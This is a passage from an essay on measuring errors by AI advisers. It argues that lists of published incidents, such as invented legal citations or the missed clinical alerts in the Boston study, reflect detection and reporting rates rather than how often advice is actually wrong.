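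Checkable errors will probably become rarer, since software can look up every citation in a draft before anyone reads it. That would save courts and governments a good deal of trouble. But readers can tell from a false footnote that nobody checked that part of the text, and they would lose that warning even though the recommendations may have had no more human thought put into them than before.

### Why incident lists give no failure rate

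An error gets onto a list of incidents only if somebody notices it, traces it to the adviser and makes it public. This happens fairly easily with invented citations, but a poor recommendation can go unnoticed, untraced or unreported. Suppose an adviser's answers contain 100 invented citations and 500 poor recommendations in a year. If one in ten of the citations and one in a thousand of the recommendations become public, the list will contain ten invented citations and, on average, half a poor recommendation. Anyone who judged by the list would think invented citations were 20 times as common as poor recommendations, when they were actually one-fifth as common.

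The Boston alerts show that such a difference is realistic. Doctors reported the absurd reminders immediately, but the same doctors, using the same system, did not report the missing ones for years.

Readers also can't calculate an error rate from a list, because the number of entries is the product of three quantities: how often people use advisers, how often the advice is wrong, and how often a wrong answer becomes public. If a list grows from 50 entries to 500, use may have grown tenfold while the advice stayed equally good, or journalists and judges may have started looking harder. The advice could even have improved while use grew more than tenfold.

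Counts of published incidents are a poor basis for comparing the two periods. Language models have produced far more published incidents than expert systems did, but they also have far more users, and reporters and opposing lawyers now look for their mistakes. A hospital's expert system in 1986 had a few dozen users and no journalist testing it. Several outlets may also cover the same incident, as when The Markup, The City, the Associated Press, Futurism and Vice all wrote about one New York chatbot.

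Wright and colleagues came closer to a rate because they had a log of every alert and didn't start from complaints, so they knew how many alerts there were to examine. Two of 201, about 1%, had failed to produce some or all of their reminders for more than two years. This is a minimum, because an alert that had never worked properly would have had no normal period to compare with. Most owners of language-model advisers could keep a similar log of questions and answers. It would show how much advice was given, but somebody would still have to judge which of it was poor.
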